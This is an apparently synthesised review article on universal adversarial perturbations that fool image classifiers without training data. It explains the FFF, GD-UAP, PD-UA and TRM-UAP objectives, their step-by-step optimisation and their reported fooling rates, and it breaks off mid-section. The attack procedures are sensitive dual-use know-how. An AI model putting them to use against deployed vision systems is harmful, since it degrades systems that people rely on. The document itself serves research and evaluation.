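# Universal adversarial perturbations made without the training data

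## Universal perturbations and what "without data" means

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "school bus" or "sea lion". Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to the pixels, called adversarial perturbations, can make such a network return a different label for a picture that looks unaltered to a person. Most of these perturbations work on only one picture, so an attacker has to compute a new one for each picture. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single faint pattern that changes the label of most pictures. The attacker computes it once and then only has to add it to each picture.

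*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that universal perturbations exist and gave the first method for finding them. The method used thousands of images from the network's training set, which an outside attacker rarely has. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) introduced the first method intended to work without those images, and others have followed. These papers use "data-free" to mean several different things, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing which meaning applies.

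### The definition and the fooling rate

Write f(x) for the label that a network f gives to an image x, and δ for the perturbation, an array of numbers of the same size as the image. Then δ is universal if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for most images x,

while no entry of δ exceeds a fixed bound in either direction. With pixel values from 0 to 255 the customary bound is 10 (papers that scale pixels to run from 0 to 1 write 10/255). A pixel of value 120 can therefore end up anywhere from 110 to 130. Ten grey levels are about 4% of the range either way.

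The bound is a numerical convention that only roughly reflects what people can see. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, note that the pattern can be visible on large plain areas of a picture. The bound also strongly affects the results, so two methods are comparable only at the same bound. When Lee, Song and Son computed perturbations on ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and tested them on the same network, 66.41% of labels changed at a bound of 8, 77.60% at 10 and 94.88% at 16.

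Those percentages are fooling rates, meaning the share of test images whose label changes when the attacker adds δ, whether or not the original label was right. Suppose the network labels eight of ten test images correctly, and adding δ changes seven labels, six that were right and one that was wrong. The fooling rate is 7/10, or 70%. The image that was first labeled wrongly counts even if its new label is correct, because the formula only compares the network's labels before and after δ is added.

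*SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against target recognition in radar images, instead leaves out of its count the images that the network got wrong before the attack, which would give 6/8, or 75%, in the example. The first count is standard for universal perturbations, according to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021). The usual test set is the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so one percentage point is 500 images.

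### Source model and target model

The source model is the network whose weights (the numbers set by training) the attacker uses to compute δ. The target model is the network the attacker wants to fool. In a white-box attack they are the same network. In a black-box attack the target is a different network whose weights the attacker cannot see, so the attack succeeds only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools a network it was not computed on. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation on VGG-19 that changed 77.8% of that network's labels. Added to the same images, it changed 53.6% of the labels given by GoogLeNet, a network with a quite different design.

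"Black-box" has other meanings too. In *SPOOF* (2025), a paper on images that fool classifiers, it describes an attacker who can read the target's outputs, either the full scores or just the top label. A pure transfer attack doesn't need those outputs. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) argue for a stricter definition, in which the attacker also lacks a large set of training images. By that standard, the transfer tests of the first method were only "semi white-box", because the perturbations were made from images the targets had trained on.

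### Where images enter the first method

The first method starts with δ at zero and a set of images. For each image x, it checks whether x + δ still gets the same label as x. If so, it computes the smallest further change that would move x + δ across the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the network's label changes. It adds that change to δ and trims δ back to the bound. After each pass, it measures the fooling rate on the same images and stops when the rate reaches a chosen level. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class on average, and obtained a fooling rate of 78.9% for GoogLeNet on the validation images.

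The method uses images as starting points for measuring the way to the boundary and to determine when to stop. It doesn't need correct labels, because it only compares the network's current output with its earlier output. In principle, any array of pixels could replace an image, because the network assigns a label to any input.

Mopuri and colleagues tried this on GoogLeNet by running the first method with different inputs.

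| What the first method worked from | Fooling rate on GoogLeNet |
|---|---|
| No data | No convergence |
| Random noise with the mean and range of the training images | 10.56% |
| Real training images | 78.5% |

A fourth number makes the middle row easier to read. Random noise within the bound of 10, used directly as the perturbation with no computation at all, changes 10.29% of GoogLeNet's labels. Running the whole algorithm on noise images therefore gained 0.27 points, or about 135 images out of 50,000. The failure with no data is less of a surprise, given that each step of the method starts from an image. (The 78.5% appears to be a slip in copying. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give 78.9% for GoogLeNet, and 78.5% is their figure for VGG-16 on the images used to compute the perturbation. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

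The test shows that, for one network and one algorithm, pushing noise across decision boundaries yields a pattern with almost no effect on real photographs. Noise can work better with a different method. GD-UAP, which Mopuri and colleagues propose, drives up the responses of many layers instead of crossing boundaries, and it reached 71.44% with the same noise on the same network. The test also doesn't prove that the images must come from the training set, because the boundary-crossing method reached 28.17% on GoogLeNet with photographs from a different collection.

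### Grades of data access

Between no data and 10,000 training images lie several intermediate positions, and the literature has occupied all of them. From least to most:

1. Nothing but the weights. The attacker starts from a random pattern and adjusts it according to its effect on the network, with no image in the computation. Mopuri and Garg describe their method this way: "all that it requires is the target network."
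2. The mean and range of the pixels. The attacker draws random noise around the mean of the training images, with a spread that puts 99.9% of the values between 0 and 255, and uses it where images would go. This is the range prior, the noise of the GoogLeNet test. The range is the same for any ordinary digital picture, so the mean is the only thing here that comes from the training set.
3. Images synthesised from the model. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, start from a noisy image and alter it until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. They call the result a class impression, and they use 10,000 of them as the first method used photographs.
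4. Artificial images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-Box Attack*, train on computer-made "jigsaw" images, which come neither from a camera nor from the network.
5. Unrelated real images, or a proxy dataset. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, use photographs from another source, which need not show any object that the target was trained to recognise.
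6. A few original images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, needed 64 ImageNet images for a fooling rate of 60% on VGG-19, and 16 images for 56%.

The last grade is data-dependent by any definition. It is included because it shows how much of the early need for images came from the algorithm. With 500 training images, the first method fooled GoogLeNet on a little over 30% of the validation set. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) also used 500 images but combined their contributions better, and reached about 90% on AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but the gap is large.

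The order of the grades also does not quite match their difficulty for the attacker. An attacker who has the weights needs only computing time to make a class impression, and so can move from the first grade to the third without obtaining anything from anyone else. Artificial images are free, and a proxy dataset can be downloaded. Apart from the pixel mean, only the sixth grade requires something that the owner of a training set could withhold.

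Papers define "data-free" differently. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, call a technique data-independent if it uses no images from the target model's training distribution, so it may still use unrelated photographs. The survey by Zhang and colleagues likewise lists a method that uses COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, as data-free. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reserves the term for methods that use no dataset at all, which excludes the fifth grade. The wider definition is more useful for asking what protection a secret training set provides, since an attacker can always find some photographs. However, a table of "data-free" results may then mix methods that use real photographs with methods that use none.

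### Data inside the data-free methods

Even papers that place their methods in the first or second grade tend to use some real images, usually in the implementation details.

Mopuri and Garg compute their perturbation without images, but they use a held-out set of 1,000 images to choose which version to save. The paper gives no source for these images. It mentions stopping when the objective levels off as an alternative, which would need no images.

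GD-UAP has the same feature, stated more openly. Every few hundred steps it measures the fooling rate on 1,000 unrelated images, stops when the rate no longer improves, and returns the best perturbation found. For networks trained on ImageNet, the 1,000 images come from Pascal VOC, another photograph collection. Mopuri and colleagues rightly call it reasonable to assume that an attacker has 1,000 unrelated images, but using them puts the "no data" result somewhere between the first grade and the fifth.

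PSP-UAP, the 2025 method of Lee and colleagues, comes closer to the protected data. It cuts its training samples out of the perturbation as it develops, but Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from the ImageNet training set to choose several of its settings, including how far to rotate and rescale the samples and how many to draw. The stopping rule also includes a fooling-rate test, and the published algorithm does not specify which images to use for it.

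These leaks probably matter little for the headline numbers. A validation check produces a single number, which is used to choose among finished versions of the pattern, so the images never shape it directly. GD-UAP with no prior information reaches a fooling rate of 58.62% on GoogLeNet, against 10.29% for random noise, and picking the best of a series of snapshots is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Lee and colleagues also report a partial check on tuning. They had separately adjusted a temperature that softens each network's class probabilities. Using one temperature for all nine networks lowered the average fooling rate on eight of them, by at most 2.44 points, and raised it very slightly on GoogLeNet. The leaks matter more when two data-free methods differ by only a point or two, because a better-chosen stopping point could account for the whole difference.

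The attacks depend more heavily on the training data through the model's weights. Every white-box version, including those in the first grade, assumes that the attacker has these weights, which were fitted to the same images the attack is supposed to do without. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu describe the learned parameters as a function of the training data that can be treated as the "model's memory", and their class impressions are an attempt to recover that memory. Black-box attacks have the same dependence, because the attacker still needs the weights of some source model. In the transfer tests of GD-UAP, the source and target models were trained on the same dataset, so the attacker had a network fitted to all the target's training images without having the images themselves.

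## Raising activations in many layers at once

An attacker who has a network's weights but no images cannot test whether a perturbation changes an image's label. *Fast Feature Fool* therefore uses the strength of the responses that the perturbation alone produces in the network's inner layers, which the attacker can compute without images. Mopuri and Garg reasoned that a pattern that produces strong responses on its own would also do so when added to a photograph, and that these false responses would overwhelm the ones that carry information about the picture. GD-UAP, which Mopuri and others published a year later, keeps this idea but changes how the attacker measures the responses and runs the search. Lee and colleagues still used both methods as baselines in 2025.

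### One run from start to finish

Both methods attack convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input and computes a number for each filter at each position. The number is high where the input matches the filter. The network then applies a non-linearity, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting numbers are the activations.

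A run of Fast Feature Fool goes as follows:

1. Fill δ with random values between −10 and 10.
2. Feed δ to the network as if it were an image. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
3. Take the mean activation at each chosen layer, multiply these means together, take the logarithm and reverse the sign. The result is the loss.
4. Compute how the loss depends on each entry of δ, and change δ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
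5. Clip δ, so that any entry above 10 becomes 10 and any entry below −10 becomes −10.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss levels off or when the fooling rate on a small held-out set stops rising.

Write ā₁(δ) for the mean activation at the first chosen layer, and so on up to the last of K layers. The loss is then

Loss = −log( ā₁(δ) × ā₂(δ) × … × ā_K(δ) ).

GD-UAP replaces the mean with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations:

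Loss = −log( ‖a₁(δ)‖₂ × ‖a₂(δ)‖₂ × … × ‖a_K(δ)‖₂ ).

For both losses, lower is always better, and only the bound on the pixels limits how far they can fall.

In simple networks such as CaffeNet and VGG-16, Mopuri and Garg choose all the convolutional layers. They leave out the fully connected layers at the end because those mainly sort features that the convolutional layers have already extracted. Mopuri and colleagues found that using only the convolutional layers gave a stronger perturbation than using all the layers.

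GoogLeNet consists largely of inception blocks, which run several convolutions side by side and join their outputs. Both methods use the activations at the end of each block, which already include those of the separate convolutions, and the activations of the convolutional layers outside the blocks. In ResNet-152, where each residual block adds its input to its output, GD-UAP also uses the last layer of each block and the convolutional layers outside the blocks. Including every layer inside the blocks produced similar fooling rates but took more computation.

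The procedure is much faster than the first method. On one graphics card, Mopuri and Garg needed 128 seconds for GoogLeNet and 54 seconds for CaffeNet. The first method, which used 10,000 images, took 13,781 and 3,947 seconds on the same networks.

Mopuri (2018) notes that runs of Fast Feature Fool also end in very similar patterns, even when they start from different noise. These patterns can be improved, though. When Mopuri and Garg started from the finished perturbation for VGG-F, a shallower network, instead of from noise, the fooling rate rose by 2.49 points on GoogLeNet, 2.37 on VGG-16 and 2.25 on VGG-19. They attribute the gain to the VGG-F pattern, which already has useful structure and fools the deeper networks to some extent.

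### Why the loss multiplies the layers

Suppose a network has two layers, and one perturbation gives mean activations of 1 and 9 while another gives 4 and 4. The first has the larger sum (10 against 8), but the second has the larger product (16 against 9). One layer alone can make the sum large, whereas a weak response in any layer keeps the product low. Mopuri and Garg want false responses at every stage of the network, so the product fits their aim. Both papers report that the product gave stronger perturbations than a sum, though neither shows the comparison.

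The logarithm has a practical purpose, which is to avoid working with products very close to zero. It also determines how much each layer counts. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the derivative of log a is 1/a times the derivative of a. Writing aᵢ for either measure of activation at layer i, the gradient of the loss is

∂Loss/∂δ = −Σᵢ (1/aᵢ) × ∂aᵢ/∂δ.

A small step that raises each aᵢ by Δaᵢ therefore lowers the loss by about Σᵢ Δaᵢ/aᵢ, the sum of the layers' proportional gains. Raising one layer's activation from 1 to 1.1 lowers the loss by about 0.1, and a layer with an activation of 9 has to rise to 9.9 for the same effect. If the loss used the sum of the activations instead, the rise of 0.9 would count nine times as much as the rise of 0.1.

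Because only proportional gains count, a layer's typical scale doesn't affect the optimization. If all the activations in one layer were a thousand times larger, the loss would shift by a constant and its gradient would stay the same. It also makes no difference whether Fast Feature Fool uses the mean activation or the total, since the two differ by a fixed factor.

The mean and the L2 norm differ in how they treat the spread of activations within a layer. In a layer with two units, activations of (5, 5) and (1, 9) have the same mean, but their L2 norms are 7.07 and 9.06. The L2 loss thus favours a few strong responses within a layer, while the product favours an even spread between layers. Favouring strong responses may help because a few strong false responses could disturb the next layer more than many weak ones, but the GD-UAP paper does not test this.

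### Getting the pixels off the bound

Clipping also creates a problem, because a step that would raise an entry of δ already at 10 has no effect. Both methods use Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.1, so each entry moves by roughly a tenth of a grey level per step. An entry that moves steadily in one direction gets from zero to the bound in about 100 steps. Once many entries have reached it, δ is saturated, and clipping cancels most updates even if a different pattern would produce a lower loss.

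Fast Feature Fool deals with this by halving every entry of δ every 300 steps, which brings them all within the range from −5 to 5. An entry at 10 drops to 5 and an entry at −4 drops to −2, so the pattern keeps its shape but every entry can move again. The fixed schedule works less well late in a run, when the entries may need more than 300 steps to return to the bound and are halved before they reach it.

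GD-UAP instead halves δ when it detects saturation. After each step, it computes the share of entries at the bound and halves δ if that share has risen by less than 0.00001 since the previous step. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for VGG-16, δ has 150,528 entries, so it is halved when at most one more entry has reached the bound. Mopuri and colleagues report that this halving consistently improved the optimisation.

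### Practising against noise

In the losses above, the network's input is δ alone, with values between −10 and 10. In an actual attack, the input is a photograph plus δ, and the photograph has values from 0 to 255. That range is more than ten times as wide, so δ alone poorly approximates the input the network receives in an attack.

In the first layer, a filter's responses to the photograph and to δ add up before the ReLU is applied. Suppose a filter gives +3 for δ alone. The activation is then 3, and all of it counts towards the loss. If the same filter gives −40 for a photograph, the total is −37, which the ReLU turns into zero, so δ has no effect at that position. If the filter gives +40 for the photograph, δ raises the activation from 40 to 43, or by 7.5%. A perturbation can thus achieve a low loss by exciting filters that real photographs often switch off or excite far more strongly.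 The mismatch between δ alone and δ added to a photograph can grow in deeper layers, because their input depends on which earlier filters were active.

The noise of the range prior addresses the difference in strength. GD-UAP adds δ to a sample d of this noise and raises the activations for the combined input:

Loss = −Σ_d log( ‖a₁(d + δ)‖₂ × … × ‖a_K(d + δ)‖₂ ).

Mopuri and colleagues generate one block of noise twice the size of an image, take random crops from it, and blur and rotate the crops. Because the same δ appears against different backgrounds, a feature of δ reliably lowers the loss only if it raises activations against many of them.

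A third version replaces the noise with real training images but keeps the same loss and still uses no labels. It is data-dependent but useful for comparison with the noise version. Photographs have edges, smooth areas and other local patterns that noise lacks, so the gap between the two versions' results indicates how much those patterns matter.

### White-box results

The table gives white-box fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images. The first column is for random noise used directly as the perturbation, and the last three are for GD-UAP.

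| Network | Random noise | Fast Feature Fool | No prior | Range prior | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.90% | 80.92% | 84.88% | 87.02% | 91.54% |
| VGG-F | 12.62% | 81.59% | 85.96% | 91.81% | 92.64% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.29% | 56.44% | 58.62% | 71.44% | 83.54% |
| VGG-16 | 8.62% | 47.10% | 45.47% | 63.08% | 77.77% |
| VGG-19 | 8.40% | 43.62% | 40.68% | 64.67% | 75.51% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.99% | not tested | 29.78% | 37.30% | 66.68% |

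On VGG-16, real images add 32.30 points to the version with no prior, and noise alone adds 17.61, a little over half as much. Much of the benefit of images for that network therefore comes from their strength rather than their content. On ResNet-152, noise adds only 7.52 points, about a fifth of the 36.90 that real images add, so most of the gain there depends on something that photographs have and noise lacks.

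These rates made the data-free approach competitive with the first method when images were scarce. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that on networks such as GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, the first method did better only when it had about 10,000 images or more.

The evidence that the L2 norm works better than the mean is limited. Without a prior, GD-UAP beats Fast Feature Fool on three of the five networks, by 2 to 4.4 points, and loses on VGG-16 and VGG-19 by 1.63 and 2.94. The two methods also use different halving rules, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Mopuri and colleagues isolated it by running both losses with the newer optimisation. The L2 norm raised the fooling rate from 88.35% to 91.54% on CaffeNet, from 72.68% to 77.77% on VGG-16 and from 65.43% to 66.68% on ResNet-152, an average gain of 3.18 points. But they used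 real training images in this test, so it shows that the L2 norm helps when the attacker has data, but not whether it helps without data.

The absolute figures also depend heavily on the setup. *TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reran GD-UAP in PyTorch, a different software framework, with settings that matched its own method. The results were 90.01% on VGG-16 and 87.34% on VGG-19, but only 45.87% on GoogLeNet. That is about 27 points higher than the range-prior column for VGG-16 and about 26 points lower for GoogLeNet. Both differences are larger than the gain from the range prior on any network in the table, so comparisons within one paper are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

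The loss contains no class scores, so the same procedure can attack networks that do something other than label whole images. Mopuri and colleagues applied it with unchanged settings to segmentation networks, which assign a category to every pixel, and measured how much the output changed on the task's usual accuracy scale. For a network based on VGG-16, the change was 49.42% with no data, compared with 9.24% for random noise. For one based on ResNet-101, it was 37.06%, compared with 8.8%. Depth estimation is a stronger test because the network outputs a distance for every pixel, so a method that relies on pushing images across class boundaries would not work. They tested the ResNet-50 version of Monodepth, which estimates depth from a single photograph. The share of pixels within a set tolerance of the true depth fell from 82.9% to 68.8% with no prior and to 46.0% with the range prior, while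 random noise left it at 82.7%. Using real images was less effective than the range prior on this measure, lowering the share to 70.8%, but caused much larger errors where it did have an effect. The squared relative error reached 10.28 with real images, compared with 3.29 with the range prior and 1.15 on clean images.

### Why the pattern affects images it was not made from

Mopuri and Garg's explanation is that false responses in one layer feed into the next and cause more false responses there, until the final layers can no longer identify what the picture shows. Mopuri and colleagues later examined this explanation with three measurements on VGG-16.

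They first measured how much δ changes the activations of a real image at each layer, as a percentage of the activations without δ:

100 × ‖aᵢ(x + δ) − aᵢ(x)‖₂ / ‖aᵢ(x)‖₂.

This percentage rose steadily with depth, as the explanation predicts. A change that is small relative to the pixel values makes up a growing share of the signal in deeper layers. A later paper, *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025), traces the weakness to the linear part of each layer, which amplifies some inputs far more than others.

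Mopuri and colleagues also measured how much the perturbations change the input to the last layer, which produces the class scores. Over 1,000 validation images, the relative change was 0.867 with no prior, 1.142 with the range prior and 3.169 with real images, and the corresponding fooling rates were 45.47%, 63.08% and 77.77%. A value of 1 means that the change is as large as the image's own features, so in the last two cases it is larger. The fooling rate rises with the relative change, but not in proportion. Between the range prior and real images, the change almost triples while the fooling rate gains less than 15 points. This is unsurprising, since moving an image further after its label has changed doesn't raise the rate.

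The value for random noise is harder to understand. Mopuri and colleagues report a shift of only 0.0006, yet the same noise changes 8.62% of labels. A shift that small should change the label only when two classes are almost tied, and 8.62% seems like a lot of near-ties. The value may be wrong, but the ordering of the other three does not depend on it.

Neither measurement explains why a pattern optimised with no image present should disturb images at all. For that, Mopuri and colleagues compared two quantities at the last convolutional layer, whose output is written F here:

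- ‖F(δ)‖₂, the response to the perturbation alone, which the attacker can raise without images;
- ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂, the change that the perturbation makes to the features of an image, which is what matters in the attack.

Mopuri and colleagues recorded both quantities during a run with no prior, each time just before δ saturated, and found them strongly correlated but not equal. They conclude that the network is not locally linear and that their method works by exploiting the correlation.

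Even if the network is perfectly linear near every photograph, its response to δ alone can differ from the change δ causes when added to a photograph. If the network is close to linear around a photograph x, that change, F(x + δ) − F(x), is roughly J(x)δ, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives at x. The response to δ alone depends on the derivatives near an empty input, where a different set of ReLUs is active.

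The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its data points come from successive stages of an optimisation that raises the response to δ. Any two quantities that grow during the same run will correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated. A more informative test would take many perturbations of equal strength, made by different methods, and check whether the response to δ alone predicts their fooling rates. The size of a change in features also doesn't determine its direction, and a large change leaves the label the same if the original class still has the highest score. The evidence also comes from a single network, VGG-16, which has a plain design where each layer feeds only the next.

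The range prior, which adds noise to the input during optimisation, raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 by 17.61 points. This is evidence that the response to δ alone is an imperfect guide to how well δ fools the network.

Raising the activations does produce a perturbation that fools the network. With no prior, GD-UAP changed about five times as many VGG-16 labels as random noise within the same bound. It is still unclear whether the perturbation works through disturbance that builds up from layer to layer or in some other way.

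If this build-up is what fools a network, a network whose layers limit it should be harder to fool. Mopuri and colleagues tested a hybrid network whose first stage is a scattering transform, a fixed operation whose output can never change by more than its input does. Perturbations computed on VGG-13 or ResNet-18 fooled the hybrid about 13 percentage points less often, on average, than they fooled the other of those two networks. The result fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because perturbations may carry over less well to a network with such a different design. Mopuri and colleagues did not compute any perturbations on the hybrid itself, because the scattering transform is hard to differentiate.

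### Why deep residual networks are harder for this method

ResNet-152 has the lowest fooling rate in every GD-UAP column of the table. The first method, which used real images, fooled it on 84.0% of the validation set, so the network is not generally resistant to universal perturbations.

A comparison of loss functions suggests that the activation loss causes the difficulty. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained perturbations with several losses, using 20,000 ImageNet images each time. The activation loss reached 95.81% on VGG-16 and 95.63% on VGG-19, but only 78.48% on ResNet-50, a shallower relative of ResNet-152. A loss that maximizes the difference between the logits of the perturbed and original images reached 94.75% on ResNet-50. The images, the network and the bound were the same, so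 the 16-point gap comes from the choice of loss.

Weng and colleagues attribute the weak result to the residual connection, the shortcut that adds a block's input to its output, but they report no experiment that isolates it. Their explanation is somewhat plausible because information in a residual network can travel along the shortcut and avoid the filters that δ excites within a block, whereas in VGG-16 all information about the picture has to pass through every disturbed layer. However, the shortcut also carries the disturbance forward.

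This explanation does not easily account for GoogLeNet, which has no residual connections. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, GD-UAP did about as badly on GoogLeNet (45.87%) as on ResNet-152 (45.96%). Both networks are deep and built from blocks, which suggests that depth or the choice of layers may also matter. The logarithm gives each chosen layer's proportional gain the same weight, and ResNet-152 has 50 residual blocks, so the first few blocks have little influence on the total. Liu and colleagues found that including every layer did not work best, especially in deep networks. For ResNet-152, their own variant of the loss raises activations only in the first 30% of layers. They argue that early layers detect generic features, such as edges and textures, while late layers respond to more specific content.

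These explanations are compatible, and the existing measurements cannot distinguish between them. Mopuri and colleagues tracked the growth of the disturbance only in VGG-16. Measuring it block by block in ResNet-152 would show whether the disturbance fails to grow there or grows without changing the label.

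## Objectives that read the weights differently

GD-UAP's loss depends only on how strongly each layer responds, and it works poorly on deep networks such as ResNet-152. Three later methods also compute a perturbation from the weights without training images, but they maximise different objectives. PD-UA (2019) adds random sampling and starts from a texture, TRM-UAP (2023) compares positive with negative responses, and IntriUAP (2025) uses the directions that each layer's weights amplify most.

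### Random sampling and a texture to start from

*Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a perturbation fools a network by making it uncertain. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through the network several times, switching off random units each time. If the outputs vary a lot, the network is uncertain about that input.

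PD-UA borrows the sampling but not the measurement. It makes ten passes with a dropout probability of 0.1, and computes the loss from the strength of the responses instead of the spread of the outputs:

Loss = −(1/10) Σ_passes Σ_layers Σ_filters log ‖response of the filter to δ‖₂.

(The printed formula multiplies the response of a switched-off filter by zero, which would make its logarithm infinite, so the sum presumably covers only the filters left on.)

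Despite its name, PD-UA raises activations much as GD-UAP does. The main difference is that PD-UA takes a logarithm for each filter, while GD-UAP takes one for each layer. With two filters, GD-UAP's L2 norm is larger for responses of 1 and 9 than for 5 and 5, but the product of the responses, which determines the sum of their logarithms, is smaller (9 against 25). PD-UA therefore favours exciting many filters moderately. The random sampling seems to matter less. Liu, Ji and colleagues also tried ordinary dropout and no dropout on VGG-16 and describe the results as comparable.

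PD-UA also replaces the random starting pattern with a texture of repeated circles, seven to a row. Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, and VGG-16 labels this pattern "honeycomb" with 100% confidence. A second term in the loss, weighted at 0.001, keeps the correlations between filter responses close to those the texture produces, so δ stays texture-like.

The table shows the effect of each change separately. All figures are white-box fooling rates without the range prior, and the GD-UAP figures come from the same paper's rerun.

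| Network | Texture alone, no optimisation | GD-UAP | GD-UAP with the texture | PD-UA without the texture | PD-UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 46.40% | 85.96% | 86.53% | 87.75% | 90.10% |
| GoogLeNet | 40.66% | 51.61% | 58.37% | 61.41% | 67.12% |
| VGG-16 | 43.69% | 45.47% | 51.63% | 48.46% | 53.09% |
| VGG-19 | 43.56% | 40.68% | 46.83% | 41.66% | 48.95% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.96% | 35.59% | 63.71% | 38.87% | 65.84% |
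| ResNet-152 | 24.12% | 28.87% | 50.35% | 32.87% | 53.51% |

On VGG-16 and VGG-19, an unoptimised picture of circles did about as well as GD-UAP. Zhang and colleagues later found that other repetitive patterns can also fool networks without optimisation.

The texture accounts for most of the gain on the residual networks. Adding it to GD-UAP raised the fooling rate by 28.12 points on ResNet-50 and 21.48 on ResNet-152, while PD-UA without the texture gained only 3.28 and 4.00 points. GD-UAP's weakness on these networks therefore comes at least partly from its search, since the activation loss can lead to a much stronger perturbation if the run starts from a better point and stays near it.

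Starting patterns other than circles can also work well. A pattern computed from GoogLeNet's gradients led to a fooling rate of 63.33% on ResNet-50, compared with 64.59% for the texture in the same comparison. The choice still matters, since eight geometric textures gave rates between 45.8% and 65.8% on that network. Picking the best one by its fooling rate requires test images, so this is another step where a data-free method uses images.

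PD-UA also has its own update rule, which filters each gradient to keep mainly the smooth, low-frequency part. When Liu, Ji and colleagues replaced the filter with plain L2 normalisation, the rate on VGG-16 fell from 53.09% to 26.31%, well below that of the untouched texture. Some of the gain in the "PD-UA without the texture" column may come from the update rule rather than the loss.

The range prior raised PD-UA to 70.69% on VGG-16 and 64.98% on VGG-19, but lowered it to 63.50% on ResNet-50 and 46.39% on ResNet-152.

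### The ratio of positive to negative responses

GD-UAP measures responses after the ReLU, where −0.1 and −50 both become zero. Its loss has no gradient through either of them, so the search gets no signal that a small push would switch the first one on. TRM-UAP, by Liu, Feng and colleagues, measures the output of each convolution before the ReLU. Write C₊ for that output with the negative values set to zero, and C₋ for the output with the positive values set to zero. For one layer, TRM-UAP maximises

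‖C₊‖₂ / ‖C₋‖₂.

In a layer with responses of 3, 4, −0.6 and −0.8, the positive part has size 5 and the negative part has size 1, so the ratio is 5. If a change in δ raises −0.6 to zero, the negative part shrinks to 0.8 and the ratio rises to 6.25, while GD-UAP's measure stays at 5. A later step can make that response positive, so that it adds to the numerator.

The full objective takes logarithms and adds up the layers, but the two sums can stop at different depths:

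maximise Σ (i = 1 to l′) log ‖C₊ at layer i‖₂ − α Σ (i = 1 to l″) log ‖C₋ at layer i‖₂.

This loss becomes GD-UAP's if the second sum is dropped and the first covers all layers. Liu, Feng and colleagues choose l′, l″ and the weight α separately for each network. On VGG-16, they use the first 80% of the convolutional layers for the positive sum and the first 70% for the negative one. On ResNet-152, they use the first 30% and 20%, respectively.

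TRM-UAP adds δ to artificial images, either random noise or jigsaw patterns, and makes the images more complex as the run proceeds. This is a form of curriculum learning, or training on easy examples first. Liu, Feng and colleagues argue that the search has trouble converging if it starts with complex patterns. The spread of the noise, or the number of jigsaw pieces, increases by a fixed step after a set number of iterations. The examples in *Supplementary Material for "TRM-UAP"* (2023) have noise with standard deviations from 10 to 110.

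TRM-UAP improves on GD-UAP most on the networks where GD-UAP is weakest. In the same setup, it gained 39.45 points on GoogLeNet and 21.50 on ResNet-152, but only 4.29 on VGG-16 and 4.01 on VGG-19. TRM-UAP averaged 86.39% over five networks. The paper lists GD-UAP's average as 64.65%, but GD-UAP's five results average 70.88%, the figure Lee and colleagues give, so the actual lead is 15.51 points.

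Adding the negative sum to a truncated positive sum raised fooling rates by around 8 to 18% for perturbations computed on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. To test truncation, Liu, Feng and colleagues varied both depths in steps of 10% and got the best white-box result by leaving some layers out. They report no run without the curriculum, so its share of the gain is unknown.

PSP-UAP keeps the truncation and curriculum of TRM-UAP but drops the negative sum. It fools ResNet-152 on 85.65% of images, against 67.46% for TRM-UAP, but does slightly worse on GoogLeNet (81.43% against 85.32%). PSP-UAP also uses different inputs, so these results don't isolate the effect of dropping the negative sum, but they do show that a method can reach high fooling rates without it.

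The need for tuning is a weakness in TRM-UAP as a data-free method, because an attacker has to choose two depths and a weight for each source network, and comparing settings by fooling rate requires images. Lee and colleagues tuned TRM-UAP as well as they could for four more networks, and its white-box fooling rates on them ranged from 64.22% on Inception-v3 to 73.26% on ResNet-50.

### The direction a layer amplifies most

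A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and most matrices stretch some inputs more than others. For example, the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches inputs in other directions by factors between 1 and 3, so (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), which is about 2.24 times as long.

The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of A. The corresponding input directions, scaled to length 1, are the right singular vectors of A. If two equally large disturbances enter this layer, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), the first comes out three times as large as the second, so an attacker who wants to disturb the output should choose (1, 1).

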